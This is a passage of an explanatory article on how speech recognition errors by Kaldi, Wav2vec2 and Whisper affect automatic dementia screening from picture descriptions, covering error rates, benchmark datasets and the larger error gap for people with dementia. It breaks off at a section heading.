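# Speech recognition errors in speech-based dementia screening and whether the lost accuracy is acceptable in clinics

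## How does a spoken test become a dementia screening result?

Speech-based dementia screening uses short recordings of people talking to identify those who may have Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, so that a clinic can examine them properly. An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, or recogniser, first turns the recording into text. A second program, the classifier, then labels the speaker as likely impaired or not. Recognisers make mistakes, and a classifier that works from text receives only their transcripts.

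Spoken tests are attractive for dementia screening because they cost little. About 55 million people have dementia and around 75% of cases go undiagnosed, according to *Alzheimer Disease Classification through ASR-based Transcriptions* (Gómez-Zaragozá, Wills and colleagues, 2023). *The Influence of Automatic Speech Recognition on Linguistic Features* (Heitz, Schneider and Langer, 2024) notes that brain scans and spinal fluid tests are too expensive and invasive to use on large populations. A recording takes a microphone and a minute or two of someone's time.

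### Why Alzheimer's disease changes speech

Alzheimer's disease impairs memory early, and speakers need memory to retrieve words and keep track of what they have already said. People who have trouble retrieving a word pause, talk around it or use a vaguer one, and those who lose track of what they have said repeat themselves. Grammar often remains intact at first while speech becomes less informative, according to the review *Linguistic Markers in Spontaneous Speech*. Espinoza and Martella (2026) reviewed 109 studies in *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* and found longer pauses, simpler sentences and "empty speech" in Alzheimer's disease. They also found longer pauses in mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that does not yet amount to dementia.

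Word-finding trouble and other language problems affect about half of people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease and over 80% of those with severe disease, according to *Proper name anomia in people with Alzheimer’s disease*. A test that relies on language will therefore have the fewest signs to detect in early cases, which are the most important to find in screening.

Speech measures differ only slightly, on average, between people with dementia and healthy people. *Beyond Individual Features* (Yoorhee and Moya-Galé, 2026) compared 309 picture descriptions by people with dementia with 243 by healthy people. Fillers such as "um" and "uh" made up 2.0% of words in the median dementia transcript and 1.5% in the median healthy one, a difference of one filler per 200 words. Average utterance length was 8.6 words in the dementia group and 9.1 in the healthy group. The largest difference was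 in repetition, with an effect size of 0.28 on a scale where 1 would mean complete separation of the groups. A recogniser that drops or alters a few words can easily shift one speaker's results by more than the typical difference between the groups.

### The Cookie Theft picture

Most of the evidence comes from one task, in which the speaker describes the Cookie Theft picture, a black-and-white drawing from a test battery for language disorders. In the drawing, a mother dries dishes in a kitchen while the sink overflows onto the floor. Behind her, a boy on a wobbly stool takes cookies from a jar for himself and his sister. The examiner shows the speaker the picture and gives an instruction such as "Tell me everything you see going on in this picture." The English recordings in *Language Impairment in Alzheimer’s Disease* last 71 seconds on average.

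To describe the picture well, a speaker has to scan the scene, find the names of things, put them in order and work out causes, such as why the water is running over. *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description* (Ambadi, Basche and colleagues, 2021) scored descriptions against a list of 23 subjects, objects and actions. After adjustment for age, education and gender, cognitively impaired speakers mentioned about 11 of them and unimpaired speakers about 13. The impaired speakers also returned more often to things they had already mentioned. Critics call the picture outdated and culturally narrow, but it is still used because the largest dementia studies have used it.

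### One recording, step by step

Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, built about the simplest complete version of the pipeline. The recogniser Whisper, from OpenAI, turns the audio file into text. The program throws out very common English words and counts the remaining single words and word pairs. It then weights each count:

weight of word w in transcript d = tf(w, d) × log(N / (1 + df(w)))

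Here tf is how often the word occurs in this transcript, N is the number of training transcripts, and df is how many of those contain the word. A word that appears in nearly every training transcript gets almost no weight.

The classifier, a logistic regression, multiplies each weight by a coefficient learned from people whose diagnosis is known. It then adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. In Samanta's model, the words "window", "sink" and "cookie" lower the probability of Alzheimer's disease, while "going", "okay" and "happening" raise it.

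The last step compares the speaker's score with a threshold, commonly 0.5. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 get different labels, so a single changed word can decide the result when a score is near the threshold.

Other pipelines differ mainly in how they turn a transcript into a classification. Heitz and colleagues tried two common designs on the same transcripts. In the first, they computed 40 linguistic features, such as vocabulary richness and average word length, and passed them to a random forest, a classifier that combines 500 decision trees. In the second, they took BERT, a pre-trained language model that turns text into numerical vectors, and trained it further to tell patients from controls. With so few transcripts, the random starting values used in training affect the resulting model, so they trained eight copies and averaged the predictions. A researcher can trace a result back to particular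 features in the first design, which is difficult with BERT.

A plain transcript leaves out pauses, which can be a sign of impairment. *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* reports that impaired speakers paused for longer when describing the Cookie Theft picture. Some systems therefore add pause lengths to the transcript or combine it with measurements of the sound.

The newest systems take the audio directly. In *ADReasoner*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a speech language model to write out its reasons before giving a label. Transcribing the audio was still one of the model's 17 training tasks, but such a system can give its answer without producing a transcript. When it does, nobody can count the recognition errors behind the answer.

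### Why software does the transcribing

A person can produce a better transcript than speech recognition software. Manual transcripts in this field follow a coding system called CHAT, which records fillers, false starts and noises such as laughter along with the words. Transcribing an hour of ordinary speech takes 11 hours on average, and clinical speech can take much longer, according to Liu, MacWhinney and colleagues (2023), in *Automation of Language Sample Analysis*.

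At the 11-to-1 rate, a 71-second picture description takes 13 minutes to transcribe by hand. Transcribing 10,000 of them would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time typing. The recogniser in *The development of an automatic speech recognition model using interview data*, which transcribed interviews from long-term care for older adults, processed about 3,600 minutes of audio per hour on one graphics card. At that speed, the same 10,000 recordings would take a little over three hours.

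One compromise is to have people correct a machine draft. Liu, MacWhinney and colleagues cut transcribers' time by up to 75% this way, though every recording still needed a trained person. They also found that most commercial recognisers are designed to delete fillers and repetitions to make the text easier to read, but these are part of the evidence in dementia screening.

### Counting the errors

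The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (one word replaced by another), D the number of deletions (a spoken word left out) and I the number of insertions (a word added that nobody said). N is the number of words in the manual transcript, which serves as the reference. Suppose a speaker says "the boy is on the um stool reaching for a cookie", and the recogniser returns "the boy is on the school reaching for cookie":

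| Reference | the | boy | is | on | the | um | stool | reaching | for | a | cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR output | the | boy | is | on | the | (deleted) | school | reaching | for | (deleted) | cookie |

That makes two deletions, one substitution and no insertions against 11 reference words, so the WER is 3/11, or 27%. The care-interview recogniser had a slightly lower WER, at 22.6%.

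The formula gives the three errors equal weight, but a classifier may not. Losing "a" makes no difference to Samanta's pipeline, which discards such words. If the classifier counts fillers, losing "um" removes a possible sign of word-finding trouble. Replacing "stool" with "school" removes an object that the speaker correctly named and adds something that is not in the picture. Two recognisers with the same WER can therefore produce transcripts that differ greatly in their usefulness to a classifier.

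WER also depends on how researchers prepare the manual transcript used as the reference. If they remove fillers from it before the comparison, the same output has a WER of 2/10, or 20%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

### Measuring the classifier

Errors in the transcript matter to a patient only through the label at the end, and that needs measures of its own:

- Accuracy is the share of all people whom the classifier labels correctly.
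- Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom it correctly flags.
- Specificity is the share of unimpaired people whom it correctly clears.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random patient is scored as more likely impaired than a random control. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) reported the first results on ADReSS, a benchmark from the same year. They tested a simple classifier on manual transcripts from 24 patients and 24 controls. Their figures correspond to 15 patients correctly flagged and 21 controls correctly cleared, which gives a sensitivity of 62.5%, a specificity of 87.5% and an accuracy of 75%. The accuracy figure alone does not show that the classifier missed nine of the 24 patients.

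Lowering the threshold would catch more patients but also wrongly flag more healthy people. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold because it measures only how well a model ranks people, which is why Heitz and colleagues used it as their main measure. Samanta's logistic regression had an AUC of 0.853, so it ranked a random patient above a random control about 85% of the time. A clinic still has to pick a threshold, and the effect of false results on patients also depends on how common dementia is among the people it tests.

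### The recordings behind the evidence

Most published results rely on a small set of recordings in American English. The University of Pittsburgh collected the Pitt corpus between 1983 and 1988, according to *Beyond surface form* (2025). TalkBank, the archive that distributes it, lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 people of unknown diagnosis. Researchers saw the participants yearly. Both the controls and the people with dementia described the Cookie Theft picture. The archive's recordings of other tasks, such as retelling a story, come only from the dementia group, so they cannot be used to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

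The Cookie Theft part has 552 transcripts from 292 people, so some people appear more than once. If one of a person's visits goes into the training data and another into the test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the speaker. Yoorhee and Moya-Galé report that the dementia group averaged 71 years and the controls 64, so a classifier could also learn to detect age instead of dementia.

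Luz and colleagues designed ADReSS to remove both problems. They selected 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without from the Pitt corpus and matched the groups for age and gender. They also reduced steady background noise, evened out the volume and supplied manual transcripts. The benchmark has a fixed split of 108 people for training and 48 for testing, so classifying one more person correctly raises test accuracy by about two percentage points. Heitz and colleagues instead divided all 156 people into ten parts at random and tested on each part in turn. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, the patients averaged 17.8 out of 30 and the controls 29.0. Separating these groups is easier than spotting the borderline cases that turn up in screening.

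The follow-up, ADReSSo, came out in 2021 and contains audio without manual transcripts, which is closer to what a clinic would have. It has 237 recordings, 166 for training and 71 for testing. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) gave the total as 242, which Luz and colleagues later corrected. The paper describes a first system that combined measurements of the sound with text from Google's recogniser. It reached 78.9% accuracy, even though the recogniser's transcripts had relatively high word error rates. This doesn't show that the errors are harmless, because ADReSSo has no manual transcripts to compare with.

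ADReSSo also leaves the examiner's voice in the recordings, which matters because examiners prompt patients more often than they prompt controls, as Heitz and colleagues observed in ADReSS. Heitz and colleagues removed the examiner's speech using time marks in the manual transcripts, which a fully automatic system would not have. Samanta, who used ADReSSo, describes no such step. The model's signs of Alzheimer's disease include "tell", "picture" and the pairs "tell going" and "going picture", which Samanta interprets as vagueness in the patients' speech. But the same words are left when common words are removed from "Tell me everything you see going on in this picture", so part of the model's success probably comes from the examiner's speech.

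Another flaw in the Pitt audio is that it contains clues to the diagnosis outside the participants' speech. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), a model trained only on the participants' voices got the diagnosis right 83.1% of the time from the interviewer's voice alone. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports that silent stretches of the recordings are enough for nearly 100% accuracy. This is probably because background noise differs between patients' and controls' recordings. A classifier that works from text does not receive that noise directly, although noise can still affect which words the recogniser gets wrong.

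Liu, Li and colleagues tested their model on two newer collections, PROCESS-1 (98 recordings) and PROCESS-2 (250 recordings, 50 of them from people with Alzheimer's disease). But most recent studies still rely on ADReSS and ADReSSo, according to *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), and therefore on descriptions of one picture in one language.

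## How do Kaldi, Wav2vec2 and Whisper differ on this speech?

Research on dementia screening often uses the speech recognisers ASpIRE (a 2016 Kaldi model), Wav2vec2 (2020) and Whisper (2022). They turn sound into words in different ways, so they make different mistakes when the sound is unclear. ASpIRE tends to output a real but wrong word, while Wav2vec2 may output a misspelled word. Whisper usually produces fluent text, but it may leave out spoken words or add words that nobody said.

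### Kaldi: separate models for sounds and words

Kaldi is an open-source toolkit for building recognisers, and ASpIRE is a ready-made English model built with it. It has three parts:

- The acoustic model, a neural network, estimates how well each speech sound fits each short slice of audio.
- A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds that make up each known word.
- An n-gram language model estimates how likely each word is after the few words before it, based on how often such sequences occur in a large body of text.

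The program then searches for the word sequence W that gives the highest combined score for the audio X:

best W = argmax P(X | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model and dictionary supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second. Suppose someone says "stool", and the sound fits "stool" with a probability of 0.6 and "school" with 0.4. If the language model gives "school" a probability of 0.004 and "stool" only 0.001, the products are 0.0016 for "school" and 0.0006 for "stool", so the system outputs "school" even though "stool" fits the sound better.

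Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues report that ASpIRE's acoustic model was trained on Fisher English, a collection of telephone conversations, with added noise and room echo. Those recordings are quite different from an older person describing a picture to an examiner. The dictionary also restricts the output to known words, so if a speaker breaks off halfway through "cookie", the fragment will usually come out as another word or disappear.

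### Wav2vec2: spelling out the sound

Wav2vec2 learns mostly from untranscribed audio. During this pre-training, it learns to pick the right representation of a missing stretch of sound from among randomly drawn alternatives. Developers then train it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech so that it learns which letters go with which sounds.

The output stage is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank" symbol. The simplest way to get text is to take the most probable symbol at each step, merge repeated letters and delete the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "c c o – o k i i e" becomes "cookie". If the network misses that one blank, the two o's merge and the output is "cokie". In training, the probability of the correct text is the sum over all the paths that reduce to it:

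P(text | audio) = Σ over paths [ Π over time steps p(symbol at that step | audio) ]

CTC needs no dictionary, so it can output strings of letters that aren't real words. Transcripts in *Useful Blunders* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) include "pookies" for cookies, "dises" for dishes and "dromg" for drying. A person can often guess what the speaker said, but a classifier that counts words, like Samanta's, would have no learned weight for "pookies" and would miss the mention of a cookie.

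Developers can add an n-gram language model to Wav2vec2 as well. The program then keeps several candidate spellings at each step and chooses among them partly by how likely the word sequence is. Li and colleagues built a language model from 16,043 utterances by other people describing the Cookie Theft picture. They tested it on the 48 ADReSS test recordings with four versions of Wav2vec2 and with HuBERT, a similar recogniser that also uses CTC. WER fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for all five, including from 55.9% to 46.9% for the smallest Wav2vec2.

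The error rate counted in letters fell much less, by 0.3 to 2.9 points, so the language model probably helped mainly by correcting the spelling of words that were almost right. It didn't remove every non-word. A version of Wav2vec2 with both this language model and extra training on picture descriptions still produced "pookies".

### Whisper: fluent text with words missing

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio in many languages. One half of the network, the encoder, turns up to 30 seconds of audio into numerical vectors. The other half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

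P(text | audio) = Π over tokens P(next token | audio, tokens so far)

Whisper's decoder predicts each new token from both the sound and the text it has already written. It therefore acts as a language model, which users cannot remove as they can with Wav2vec2. The decoder also adds punctuation.

This makes Whisper's transcripts readable, but context can outweigh the sound. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) looked at the token probabilities for one segment of dementia speech. The most probable sequence began "Water is the picture", but the final output began "This is the picture". A recogniser that repairs an odd or broken sentence can hide a sign of impairment.

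In the test recordings of people with dementia, four sizes of Whisper kept only 4–7% of the fillers ("um" and "uh"). Akinrintoyo and colleagues also found that a filler could corrupt the word after it, as when "uh distinct" became "staked". When people spoke very quietly, Whisper sometimes returned no text.

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services and noted that Whisper sometimes removed repeated words. Losing repetitions could be more serious than losing fillers, because repetition differed more than any other feature between dementia and healthy transcripts in Yoorhee and Moya-Galé's comparison.

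Larger versions of Whisper also delete words. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) tested three sizes on spontaneous speech from older people and found word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1%. Whisper deleted 4.1–4.6% of words, which made up nearly half of all errors, and it was especially likely to omit hesitations.

### Invented text

Whisper can also produce whole phrases that nobody said, called hallucinations. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were controls. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed each recording twice, looked for differences and checked the suspicious cases by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably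 an undercount, because the method misses inventions that were the same both times.

In one recording the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got the sentence roughly right and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In the second run it added a different cooking instruction. Whisper ended another speaker's Cinderella story with "Thank you for watching!", which suggests that its training data included captions from online videos.

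Whisper's transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls. Silence may explain part of the difference. The recordings of people with aphasia contained no detectable speech for 41% of their length, against 15% for controls, and the decoder can produce plausible text even when there is little speech to transcribe. But in Koenecke and colleagues' statistical model, raising the share of silence from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by only about 1.3.

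OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. That December, the researchers re-ran the 187 recordings for which Whisper had earlier produced invented text. It still did so for 12, nine of them from people with aphasia. The researchers also re-ran 250 randomly chosen recordings and found one new case. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced nothing comparable on the same 187 recordings, but this comparison is biased against Whisper because the recordings were selected for its failures.

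The larger comparison by Mei and colleagues doesn't have this problem, and it too found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 were in speech by people with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of recordings in the aphasia group and at least 0.2% in the control group. The paper came out in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, before the update, so it can't show how often current versions invent text.

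Neither study included people with dementia. Akinrintoyo and colleagues saw Whisper invent text when it failed on dementia speech, but they didn't report how often. The aphasia recordings averaged 15.5 seconds. If the early-2023 rate for aphasia applied to dementia and rose in proportion to recording length, roughly 8% of 71-second picture descriptions would contain invented text. The update should have lowered that figure, but nobody seems to have measured by how much for dementia.

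### Error rates on ADReSS

Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues tested all three designs on the 108 recordings in the ADReSS training set. Their table gives the average WER per transcript, in percent:

| Recogniser | All speakers | Controls | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi ASpIRE | 61.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| Wav2vec2-large-xlsr-53 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 68.4 |
| Wav2vec2-xls-r-1b | 41.1 | 38.9 | 43.3 |
| Whisper-base | 44.0 | 44.1 | 44.0 |
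| Whisper-large | 30.2 | 29.1 | 31.3 |

Whisper-large had the lowest error rate, with a mean of 30.2%, but its errors varied widely between speakers (standard deviation 21 points). Model size mattered as well as design, since the larger Wav2vec2 made fewer errors than the small Whisper-base. Patients and controls had similar error rates in most rows.

In these 2023 results, even the best recogniser made about three errors for every ten words. How much of this seemingly disqualifying error rate comes from the recogniser depends on how the researchers counted errors.

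### Why WER can't be compared across papers

Large Whisper models have scored about 30%, 35% and 46% on ADReSS in different studies. The 35% is a median and the other two are means. The highest figure comes from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, who tested 18 recognisers, including four that Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues had used:

| Recogniser | Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues | Liu, Feng and colleagues |
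|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec2-large-xlsr-53 | 65.0% | 55.7% |
| Wav2vec2-xls-r-1b | 41.1% | 49.9% |
| Whisper-base | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Whisper-large | 30.2% | 45.3% |

Whisper-large leads by 11 points in the first column and by less than 5 in the second. One likely cause of the difference is how the researchers cut the audio. Liu, Feng and colleagues split each recording into single utterances, transcribed them separately and joined the results. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues describe no such step. Whisper was trained on 30-second clips and uses earlier text as context, so short clips should put it at a disadvantage. Consistent with this, both Whisper models did worse in the second column, by 14 and 15 points, while one Wav2vec2 model did better by 9.

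Splitting the recordings into utterances can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also split ADReSS into utterances, and when they tested five of the same recognisers without a language model, their WERs were 5 to 9 points lower than those of Liu, Feng and colleagues. Li and colleagues scored only the 48 test speakers and removed unintelligible words from the reference transcripts, and either choice could have lowered their WERs.

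Fillers probably explain less. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues kept them in the manual transcripts, but fillers make up only about 2% of the words in dementia speech, so losing all of them adds only about 2 points to the WER. Mei and colleagues tried five ways of cleaning the text, from leaving everything in to removing fillers, word fragments and repetitions. For speakers with aphasia, the average WERs stayed within 2 points of each other, but Whisper beat Amazon's recogniser with minimal cleaning and lost to it with extensive cleaning.

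The method of averaging can affect WER more than cleaning does. If one person says 200 words and the recogniser makes 20 errors, while another says 20 words and it makes 10, their WERs are 10% and 50%, with a mean of 30%. Pooling the words gives 30 errors in 220 words, or 14%. Mei and colleagues calculated WER both ways on their own data, and the mean over recordings was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than the pooled figure. People who say very little influence the mean more than the pooled figure, and some of them are among the most impaired.

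A paper that reports a 25% error rate does not necessarily have a better recogniser than one that reports 35%, so the safest comparisons are between recognisers in the same study.

### Where error rates stand in 2026

Error rates on recent recordings are much lower than on ADReSS. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, recorded 208 German speakers at nine memory clinics: 83 healthy controls, 59 people with MCI and 66 with dementia. They tested Whisper-large-v3 and two newer recognisers, Parakeet from Nvidia and OWSM-CTC, which produces its output through CTC as Wav2vec2 does. WER for all speakers, in percent, depended heavily on the task:

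| Task | Whisper-large-v3 | Parakeet | OWSM-CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 9.0 | 9.7 | 14.1 |
| Describing a picture | 12.1 | 11.7 | 18.5 |
| Describing the picture from memory | 12.9 | 16.1 | 20.6 |
| Retelling the story | 16.9 | 21.4 | 23.7 |
| Naming drawings of objects | 17.6 | 17.9 | 32.9 |
| Naming animals for one minute | 17.7 | 22.4 | 37.7 |

Whisper had the lowest error rate on five of the six tasks, and Parakeet slightly outperformed it on the sixth, picture description. All three recognisers did much better on connected speech than on lists of animals, where it is hard to predict each word from the one before.

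Whisper-large-v3, released in 2023, produced both the 12% WER in Braun and colleagues' German tests and the 46.0% WER that Liu, Feng and colleagues measured on ADReSS without any extra training, so the difference does not reflect progress in speech recognition. The two tests differed in language and in recording quality. Braun and colleagues used the same model of iPad at every clinic, in quiet rooms, whereas the ADReSS audio comes from the 1980s. They also standardised fillers before scoring, so dropped "um"s probably added little to Whisper's WER. A clinic with a decent microphone can reasonably expect a WER closer to the German figures than to those for ADReSS, but it would have to check on its own patients.

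Other recent results fall in a similar range. *CCMAN* (2026) gives an average WER of about 20% for Whisper, Wav2vec2 and Nvidia's speech toolkit NeMo on manually transcribed speech from an online cognitive testing platform. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested the small and medium versions of Whisper on commands to a voice assistant. The average WER was about 12% for cognitively normal older adults and 32% for those with dementia.

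## Are more errors made on the speech of people with dementia?

On average, speech recognisers make more errors on the speech of people with dementia. Most comparisons show a higher WER for them than for healthy older adults, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to about 26 percentage points, depending on the recogniser, the speaking task and how researchers prepare the reference transcripts. The gap is smaller for people with MCI, and studies disagree on whether it exists.

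### Reading the same words aloud

People with dementia tend to say different things from healthy people, and some things are harder to recognise than others. Having everyone read the same text removes that difference. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's voice assistant, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on." Thirty were cognitively normal, 28 had MCI and 25 had dementia.

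The researchers ran 29 commands per person through the small and medium versions of Whisper and compared the output with human transcripts. The average word error rate was about 12% for the cognitively normal group, 14% for the group with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for the dementia group. They excluded four speakers with severe impairment, some of whom could not finish reading the commands, so the gap across all stages of dementia is probably larger.

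The people with dementia were also seven years older on average than the cognitively normal group. To separate diagnosis from such differences, Cohn and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression suited to data in which each person contributes many measurements. In outline:

WER = baseline + diagnosis + recogniser + command type + interactions + personal background + speaker offset + command offset

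Personal background covers age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants. The two offsets account for some speakers and some commands being consistently harder to transcribe. In this model, dementia raised WER by 14 percentage points (coefficient 0.14, p < 0.001). MCI raised it by only 0.4 points (p = 0.87). If MCI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 87% of the time.

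The dementia gap was much smaller with medium Whisper (0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06) than with small Whisper (0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22). Here 0.14 is the average gap and −0.08 is the interaction between dementia and recogniser, with medium coded as +1 and small as −1. Cohn and colleagues chose these sizes because both run on a laptop, which keeps patients' recordings private. A clinic that picks the smallest recogniser for the same reason could lose a lot of accuracy on the patients with dementia it most wants to find.

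By the same arithmetic, the gap also varied by type of command, from about 25 points for smart-home commands to 12 for questions and 5 for reminders. Smart-home commands average between four and five words and reminders about eight, so one wrong word raises WER more in a smart-home command. Length explains only part of the difference, though, because the gaps work out at roughly 1.1 extra wrong words per smart-home command and 0.4 per reminder.

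### Six tasks at German memory clinics

The German recordings by Braun and colleagues show how the gap changes with the task. Their groups were unusually well defined. Patients needed an established diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease under research criteria that use biological evidence, such as spinal fluid tests and brain scans. Controls had to have no memory complaints and score close to or above the norm for their age on a standard set of cognitive tests. The average age was 69 for controls, 71 for people with MCI and 72 for people with dementia.

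These are the average WERs for Whisper-large-v3, in percent:

| Task | Controls | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| Describing a picture | 7.6 | 10.5 | 18.5 |
| Describing the picture from memory | 8.4 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| Retelling the story | 10.8 | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Naming drawings of objects | 10.9 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
| Naming animals for one minute | 13.9 | 21.6 | 18.9 |

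On five of the six tasks, Whisper's error rate for people with dementia was at least twice its rate for controls. The gap was 11 points for picture description. On animal naming, however, Whisper and OWSM-CTC both made slightly more errors on the speech of people with MCI than on that of people with dementia.

A clinic should test a recogniser on patients, because two recognisers that perform similarly on healthy volunteers can differ widely on people with dementia. In a story-retelling task, Whisper and Parakeet had error rates of 10.8% and 11.7% for controls, but 25.2% and 37.4% for people with dementia.

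Braun and colleagues give only group averages, with no measure of spread and no significance tests, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why the results for MCI differ

In the German data, WER was higher for people with MCI than for controls in all 18 combinations of task and recogniser. All 18 results come from the same people, so they aren't independent, but they still seem to conflict with the finding of Cohn and colleagues.

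The conflict is weaker than it looks. On story reading, the German task most like reading commands, Whisper's gap between controls and people with MCI was only 3.2 points. Cohn and colleagues' study was too small to rule out a gap that size, because the standard error in their model was about 2 points and their result is compatible with anything from a WER 4 points lower in MCI to one 5 points higher.

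The two studies also used different definitions of MCI. Cohn and colleagues' MCI group had scored 20 to 25 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, and none had a clinical diagnosis of MCI. A healthy person can sometimes score 25. The German patients had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and the strict criteria for controls would have widened the contrast further.

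The task probably matters too. Whisper's MCI gap was about 3 points for reading and for describing a picture in view, but 7 to 9 points for the four tasks that require people to remember something or find isolated words. Reading a short command requires neither, and Cohn and colleagues expect a larger gap in spontaneous speech. They also cite Liang and colleagues (2022), who had analysed the same collection of Alexa commands and found WERs of 22% for cognitively normal speakers and 27% for those with MCI. The choice of recogniser may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

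### Voice and articulation

Cohn and colleagues measured the sound of each command to find out what made it hard to transcribe. People with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch than the cognitively normal group. Their voices also had more shimmer, which is variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next.

Quieter speech and more shimmer both went with more errors. So did a lower pause ratio, the share of the recording taken up by silence. This is odd, because dementia usually brings more pauses, but in this study the people with dementia paused less. The researchers suggest that the task may be responsible: speakers had to pause after "Alexa", and those with dementia may have paused for less time. (One sentence in the paper's discussion gives the link between pauses and errors the other way round, but the regression results are clear.)

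A change of one standard deviation in any of these three traits added only 1 or 2 points to WER, so a speaker who was one standard deviation worse on all three would have a WER about 4 points higher. That leaves most of the 14-point gap unexplained.

Badly formed speech sounds, which Cohn and colleagues did not measure, could account for some of the rest. Soroski, da Cunha Vasco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data*, give the examples of "ook" for "cookie" and "tid" for "kid". The effect of articulation can be large in multiple system atrophy, a disease that damages the control of movement and often causes dysarthria, or slurred speech. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease* reports a WER of 37.9% for people with it and below 15% for controls and people with Parkinson's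 disease, and attributes the difference to more severe dysarthria. Slurring is much less typical of Alzheimer's disease, so its effect there should be smaller.

### What people say and how much

In the German recordings, Whisper's WER gap between controls and people with dementia was almost as large for reading the story (10.2 points) as for describing the picture (10.9 points). If dementia raised WER mainly by changing what people say, the gap should shrink when everyone reads the same text. The similar gaps therefore suggest that most of the gap in picture description comes from how people with dementia speak rather than which words they choose. But reading aloud doesn't test the voice alone, because a reader with dementia may lose their place, repeat a phrase or restart a sentence, which breaks up the word sequences that a recogniser relies on.

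Content seems to matter more when the task is harder. Braun and colleagues partly attribute the higher error rates on such tasks to short, fragmentary answers, hesitations and long pauses. Their figures for MCI fit this explanation well, since the gap at least doubled when people had to remember or retrieve words. The dementia figures fit less well, because retelling the story widened the gap to 14 points but describing the picture from memory narrowed it to 8.5.

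Short answers can also inflate WER because the number of words spoken is the denominator. If the examiner's prompts add 10 words to the output that are not in the reference transcript, WER rises by 7 points for a speaker who said 150 words and by 20 points for one who said 50. Examiners prompt patients more often, which adds more of these words. In a more extreme example from Soroski and colleagues, inserting 30 words into a six-word transcript produces a WER of 500%, while deleting 30 words from a 36-word transcript produces a WER of only 83%.

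To check for such inflation, Soroski and colleagues also calculated the match error rate, which divides the errors by the errors plus the correctly recognised words and so can't exceed 100%. Inflation from inserted words would have put WER well above the match error rate, but the two were similar for both patients and controls, so insertions probably had little effect in that study. The result could be different for a recogniser that often outputs words nobody said, or for recordings with a lot of examiner speech.

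### Age and recording conditions

Age explains little of the gap in these studies, although older voices are harder to recognise and people with dementia are often older than the controls. In Cohn and colleagues' main model, each year of age added about 0.14 points to WER, so the seven-year difference between their groups accounts for about one point. The German groups differed in age by less than three years, and the patients and controls in ADReSS are matched for age.

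Distance to the microphone is harder to rule out. Cohn and colleagues' participants joined from home over Zoom, so a quiet recording could mean a weak voice or a person sitting far from the computer. The German clinics used identical tablets in quiet rooms, and the gap on picture description was still about 11 points, so equipment is unlikely to be the main cause. But patients may have sat further from the tablet or turned away from it more often.

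Old recordings raise the error rate for everyone, which can make the difference between groups look less important. *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 28.5% for controls and 40.1% for patients on ADReSS. The gap of 11.6 points is close to the German one for picture description, but the patients' rate is only 1.4 times the controls' rate, compared with 2.4 times in the German recordings. Some of the ADReSS gap may come from background noise, which probably differs between patients' and controls' recordings in the Pitt corpus.

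### Two different gaps on ADReSS

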